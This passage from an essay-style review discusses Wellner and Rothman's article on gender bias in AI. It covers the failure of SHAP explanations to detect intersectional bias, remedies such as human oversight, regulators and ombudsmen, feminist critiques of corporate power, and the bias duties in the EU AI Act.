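They generated data on 120 applicants with five features: teamwork skills, relevant experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. They trained a neural network on the data and examined it with SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's decisions. SHAP varies an applicant's features, records how the score changes and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights show how important each feature was. On average across the 120 applicants, night shifts and experience mattered most, while gender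 and race seemed to matter little. Specialists would probably have dismissed the small weights for gender and race as noise, since a second network, trained on data without gender or racial bias, produced small weights too.

Huang and colleagues had built a strong bias against Black women into the data. The network rejected all ten Black women, compared with 72% of applicants overall, although the women's average qualifications were the same as the other groups'. It was neutral towards Black men, white men and white women.

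SHAP missed the bias partly because its formula gives gender and race separate weights, and here neither had any effect without the other. Changing only a white man's gender, or only his race, left the decision unchanged, which lowered the importance of both features. Averaging across applicants then hid much of the remaining importance. To take invented figures, if gender had an importance of 0.5 for the ten Black women and 0.02 for the other 110 applicants, the average would be 0.06.

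Huang and colleagues conclude that technical experts should not search for bias largely on their own. Every explanation method simplifies the model, and experts tend to choose simplifications that suit the biases they already know. Many biases are little known outside the group that suffers from them. Huang and colleagues therefore want affected people to help design and use these methods, and investigators to run several with different assumptions. When Huang and colleagues averaged the SHAP values for the Black women alone, gender and race stood out clearly.

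The experiment is better evidence against relying on SHAP than for this conclusion. A simple table of rejections by gender and race would have shown ten rejections out of ten. At a rejection rate of 72%, that would happen by chance only about 4% of the time (0.72 to the power of 10), which is enough to justify a closer look. In Wellner and Rothman's own account of a better process, the specialists learn from existing theory that gender and race can combine in this way, without needing an applicant to tell them.

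Still, someone has to know which groups to compare. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible combinations, many of them with too few people for a reliable comparison, and a person who has encountered a bias can say which combinations to check. Courts can overlook a combination too. Huang and colleagues recall that General Motors fired every Black woman at its St. Louis assembly plant in 1974. A judge dismissed the resulting discrimination case because the company had white female and Black male employees.

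### Human involvement

Wellner gives a different reason for keeping people involved. Following the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, she argues that algorithms can recognise patterns but cannot refer to abstract ideas like gender or race, so people have to supply the meaning. This argument is much weaker now that language models can discuss both ideas at length. But her proposal doesn't depend on it, because even a system that understood gender perfectly would not have the authority to decide which inequalities a company or a government should accept.

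People make some of these decisions before training begins, when they define the problem. Fahimi and colleagues give the example of the Austrian public employment service, which designed an algorithm to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm lowered the predicted chances of women, people with care responsibilities and non-European citizens. The service planned to support only people whose predicted chances were between 25% and 66%, because it expected those above that range to find jobs by themselves and considered those below it unlikely to succeed.

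The predictions may well have been accurate, because women did have lower chances on the Austrian labour market. Deleting gender would have left care responsibilities as a proxy for it, and an algorithm that gave women and men equal scores would have hidden a real disadvantage. Fahimi and colleagues take the case from the mathematician Paola Lopez, who argues that such figures can help to diagnose inequality. The service could have kept the model and its predictions but changed its policy, giving the most help to people with the worst chances.

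Having people check individual results is a weaker safeguard. A reviewer who sees one woman rejected for a career break may find the reason plausible, and the problem shows only in the totals. Reviewers may also share the bias. A company can test for this by sending its reviewers pairs of applications that differ only in gender.

Wellner also wants users to develop "AI literacy", which includes knowing that a system may be biased, recognising when it is, and being able to report the bias or choose another option. Users of Smart Compose could recognise and report the bias because they saw the wrong pronoun on their screens. The women whom Amazon's recruiting tool marked down never saw how it scored anyone else, so they could not tell that it was biased.

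### Whether AI systems can become feminist

Machine education comes closest to answering the question in Wellner and Rothman's title. Wellner, who credits the idea to the joint article, says that algorithms should learn to distinguish good from bad. That suggests AI systems can come to treat people equally, but only if people educate them to. Wellner rejects the fatalistic view that such systems can only reflect society, and she would like to treat their biases as an opportunity to find new ways of fighting bias.

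People can take that opportunity only if they can see the bias. By this standard, stopping Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns was a poor choice. It prevented the wrong pronoun from being suggested for female investors, but the algorithm learned nothing about them and users could no longer notice the bias.

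## How the article was received and developed

### Who cites the article

Researchers in several fields have cited Wellner and Rothman's article, but nobody seems to have published a sustained critique of it. In November 2025, PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed ten works that cite the article. Wellner wrote one of them, a reply to reviewers about imagination and AI art. The others include Drage and Mackereth's paper on hiring software, and papers on medical scheduling, the right to an explanation, software that reads facial expressions, chatbots that answer religious questions, and AI-generated images of nurses in aged care.

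In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) cite Wellner and Rothman's article once, alongside three other works, to support the claim that racist structures will persist in AI unless people intervene. They neither use nor dispute the article's account of the remedies.

The results of Shanklin and colleagues do bear on those remedies, though. American clinics often book two patients into one slot because some patients don't turn up. Software predicts each patient's chance of coming, and a second step assigns the slots to minimise patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime. The schedule that does this best puts the patients least likely to come into the shared slots or the slots just after them. If both patients in a half-hour slot arrive, one waits 30 minutes and the next patient may start late too. Black patients in the United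 States have historically missed more appointments, partly because more of them are poor, so they get more of these slots. Shanklin and colleagues compare four ways to change this.

| Change | Gap in waiting time between Black and other patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Make no individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predict without socio-economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the racial group likely to wait longer | Not significant | 1% |
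| Minimise waiting for the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

Removing features such as postcode and employment status still left a gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlated with race. The best method kept the accurate predictions, used race openly and changed only what the clinic did with the predictions. Asking only whether a bias is in the data or the algorithm is therefore not enough. Wellner uses "algorithm" broadly enough to cover both the prediction and the scheduling, so the clinic could not tell from the answer "the algorithm" which step to change.

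### Toupin's six meanings of feminist AI

PhilArchive's list omits the communications scholar Sophie Toupin's fuller discussion of the article. Her *Shaping feminist artificial intelligence* (2023) distinguishes six meanings of "feminist AI". The examples below come from the Turkish translation, *Feminist Yapay Zekâyı Şekillendirmek* (2025).

| Feminist AI as | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
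| Model | Training a small system on feminist material | Caroline Sinders's unfinished chatbot, for which feminists collected texts in public workshops |
| Design | Including people whom developers usually leave out | Workshops by feminist.ai, a group in Los Angeles |
| Policy | Paying for feminist systems with public money | Two million Canadian dollars for a research network, 2021–2024 |
| Culture | Changing the norms that technologies carry | Wellner and Rothman's article |
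| Discourse | Using the term as a label for criticism of AI or hopes for it | A University of Florida heading for books on gender, race and technology |
| Science | Questioning the idea of intelligence behind AI | *Surrogate Humanity*, by Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora |

According to Toupin, Wellner and Rothman divide the norms behind gender bias into three kinds. Social norms link a technology with one gender, as when a company designs a dishwasher with women in mind. Physical norms treat one kind of body as universal, and her example is face recognition that works far better for white men than for Black women. Cognitive norms are assumptions about people's mental skills and abilities, and the example is a postcode that determines whether someone gets credit. This example is less convincing, because the postcode is a proxy for race and has little to do with mental ability.

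According to Toupin, Wellner and Rothman argue that changing these norms will lead to feminist AI. Their answer is therefore broader than a list of technical remedies, since rebalancing a dataset cannot fix the association between women and dishwashers.

The term "feminist AI" is older than Wellner and Rothman's article. Toupin traces it to a 1995 paper by Alison Adam, a British computer scientist and historian of science. In 1993 Adam's student Chloe Furnival had built a prototype to help women who couldn't afford a lawyer bring sex discrimination cases. It was never used, for lack of money. According to Keyes and Creel's *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (2022), Adam proposed that the system show a woman similar past cases and let her decide whether to proceed. Most legal programs of the time predicted whether a case would succeed, which could discourage women who already expected the courts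 to treat them badly.

Furnival's program was feminist because of its purpose. Wellner and Rothman ask about systems built for other purposes, such as translation and hiring. A hiring tool could treat women and men equally, and so count as feminist in their sense, without helping any woman challenge an employer. Atanasoski and Vora go further and say there is no such thing as feminist AI. In their view, the idea comes from a wish to include more people in a system that needs radical change.

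### Whether the remedies leave power untouched

Toupin similarly concludes that feminist AI has not yet moved beyond inclusion and does little to question the economic system in which companies build AI. Keyes and Creel warn that better representation in data can even strengthen the organisations that control the data. When critics showed that face recognition worked badly for some groups, companies used this as a reason to collect more images of people in those groups and extend their surveillance.

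Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, adapt the seven principles of their earlier book to AI. The first two principles, to examine power and to challenge it, lead them to ask who profits from AI, since corporations have captured most of the research. One of their examples is tenant-screening software, which gives landlords a tenant's eviction record, arrests and credit score. Tenants have no comparable tool for finding out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs, and Klein and D'Ignazio would prefer systems that serve tenants.

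Toupin criticizes the whole field of feminist AI, Keyes and Creel criticize anyone who treats representation as a sufficient remedy, and Klein and D'Ignazio criticize corporate AI. None of them singles out Wellner and Rothman, but their criticisms apply to the article's approach. A company can adopt all five remedies in Wellner's classification and still decide alone what its system is for. Even if the screening software became equally accurate for women and men, landlords would still know far more about tenants than tenants knew about them.

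The objection shows that removing bias is not enough, but the bias should still be removed, because a woman whom the software wrongly rejects needs somewhere to live, whoever owns it.

Keyes and Creel also want critics to build alternatives, and they suggest a technical one, federated learning. In ordinary machine learning, a company gathers everyone's data in one place to train one model. In federated learning, the raw data stay on each person's device, and developers combine what the model learns there. The company usually still sets the goal, so Keyes and Creel favour a "multitask" version in which participants can set their own goals. Hebrew-speaking women could, for instance, train a model to suggest feminine verb forms without handing over their messages. Keyes and Creel call this a partial solution. It would give the women control of their data but not of WhatsApp, which could refuse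 to use their model.

Wellner accepts part of the objection. *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation* (Wellner 2024) cites critics who complained in 2015 that postphenomenology overlooks power relations. Their complaint predates the joint article, but the article uses the method they criticised. Wellner also told Rändi that the technical limits on making AI less opaque can be overcome, but that commercial considerations are a different matter. She proposes regulation, and her 2022 article says that companies might cooperate because they want ethical algorithms, but that states should compel them if they don't. Regulation would limit what owners can do with their systems without changing who owns them, so it won't satisfy a critic who thinks that private ownership is the problem.

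### A regulator that inspects in confidence

In the first of her two proposals from 2022, Wellner suggests that a regulator inspect AI algorithms and datasets without making companies' trade secrets public. She takes the idea from SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI. The regulator would work like the US Food and Drug Administration. When a company wants to sell a new drug in the United States, it tells the agency how it developed the drug. The agency keeps this information confidential and checks, on behalf of patients, that the drug is not toxic and that it works.

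Amazon's recruiting tool shows how this could help. A regulator could have seen that most people in the training data were men and compared the tool's scores for women and men with similar experience, without revealing anything to Amazon's competitors.

Unlike a drug, an algorithm keeps changing after approval because companies retrain it, so a regulator would have to repeat its tests after each important change. This would take many more staff than a single inspection. The regulator would also need a standard of fairness, which inspecting the code can't provide.

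Confidentiality has a drawback too, because rejected applicants and outside researchers couldn't see the evidence and would have to trust the regulator. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing error rates for women and men while keeping the code secret.

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and this approach would suit AI particularly well. For example, they could approve a hiring tool for choosing engineers but not nurses.

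### An ombudsman for users' complaints

Wellner's second proposal is for people who have noticed a bias and can't get anyone to listen. Large companies often send automatic replies written for predictable problems, and bias is not one of them. Users can go to the press or post on social media and hope the publicity will pressure the company. They can also go to court, but that is slow and expensive.

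An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints. Democracies introduced the office to protect citizens from bureaucracies, which, like algorithms, apply general rules in place of individual judgement. Wellner suggests that the ombudsman could be a government body that demands answers from companies and sometimes opens investigations itself, or that every company above a certain size could have to appoint one. Either way, the company would have to give a coherent reply within a reasonable time.

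A government ombudsman looks stronger than a company one, because an ombudsman on the company's payroll may hesitate to embarrass it. A government ombudsman could also combine complaints that prove little separately. In the Apple credit card case, where two couples complained, an ombudsman could have asked the bank for the credit limits and borrowing histories of thousands of married customers and compared them.

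The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Wellner gives the ombudsman power to investigate but does not say that it could order a company to change anything. When Gmail suggested "him" for an investor, Google had a coherent reply, that most investors are men, and under this scheme the matter might have ended there. Second, somebody has to notice the bias first, and Wellner recognises in her 2024 guide that rejected job applicants may be unable to. The power to open an investigation without a complaint and the confidential regulator matter more for hidden biases.

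### The 2024 guide to regulation

The guide addresses a different problem, the speed at which laws on AI go out of date. The European Commission published the first draft of the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It listed applications of AI and ranked them by risk. After ChatGPT became popular, legislators decided the Act had to cover such systems, and negotiations lasted until December 2023. Wellner expects newer forms of AI to cause the same problem.

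Wellner suggests that regulators organise risks by how people relate to a system instead of listing applications. She uses her four algorithmic relations for this, which the guide credits to her solo papers without citing the article with Rothman. For each relation she asks three questions, adapted from Verbeek's work on politics: in what space does the system operate, what political action does it affect, and what is at stake?

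| Relation | Example of a risk | What regulators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic body | Cameras that identify people at a demonstration | Treat political uses of bodily data differently from commercial ones |
| Maximum opacity | News feeds that hide calls to demonstrate | Require companies to explain the logic of a system, and cooperate across borders |
| "Her" | Chatbots that steer users towards a purchase or a political act | Require disclosure of the context and purpose of a dialogue, and reduce bias in suggested text |
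| Background collection | Political advertisements that only their targets can see | Make the advertisements public so that opponents can reply |

Her best argument for this approach uses the example of an imagined technology that identifies people from a distance by their genes. A law about identifying people by their bodies would cover this technology, unlike a law that names face recognition. That is a good reason to draft laws broadly, but a lawyer could reach the same conclusion without postphenomenology. Broad laws are also harder for a company to apply, because it can check whether its product is on a list more easily than it can work out which relation the product creates.

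Wellner discusses gender less in the guide than in her earlier work. Several of her examples concern gender bias, but her recommendations address it explicitly only for autocomplete and similar features, where she wants regulators to prevent or minimise gender, racial and age bias. Most of the other recommendations concern surveillance, elections and disinformation.

It adds one remedy that the five-part classification lacked. Wellner calls it "relegation" when a system takes over a decision and the user cannot refuse. She wants the law to reveal when this happens and help users regain control. She also wants those affected to be compensated for financial losses or damage to their human rights. Retraining a hiring tool would help future applicants, but compensation could help the women it has already rejected.

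### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act treats systems that control access to employment as high-risk. Chatbots fall into a lower category, and their operators mainly have to tell users they are talking to a machine. Wellner told Rändi that gender equality is a founding principle of the Act, although the text does not always mention it directly. She was pleased that the Council of Europe's convention on AI, released in May 2024, does mention it directly. Its Article 10 calls on the countries that join to ensure that AI systems respect equality, including gender equality. She also hoped the new European rules would give researchers the data to detect pay gaps like the one on eBay, since such data are hard to obtain.

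The Act's main duty on bias is in Article 10. In the version the EU adopted in 2024, companies that supply high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for hiring systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer hold.

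Article 10 puts special emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. Wellner described this kind of loop in Gmail's suggestions, although an email feature would probably not count as high-risk. Examining the training data would probably have exposed the fault in Amazon's recruiting tool. It would be less useful for the system for judging teachers that O'Neil described, because every grade in its data could be correct.
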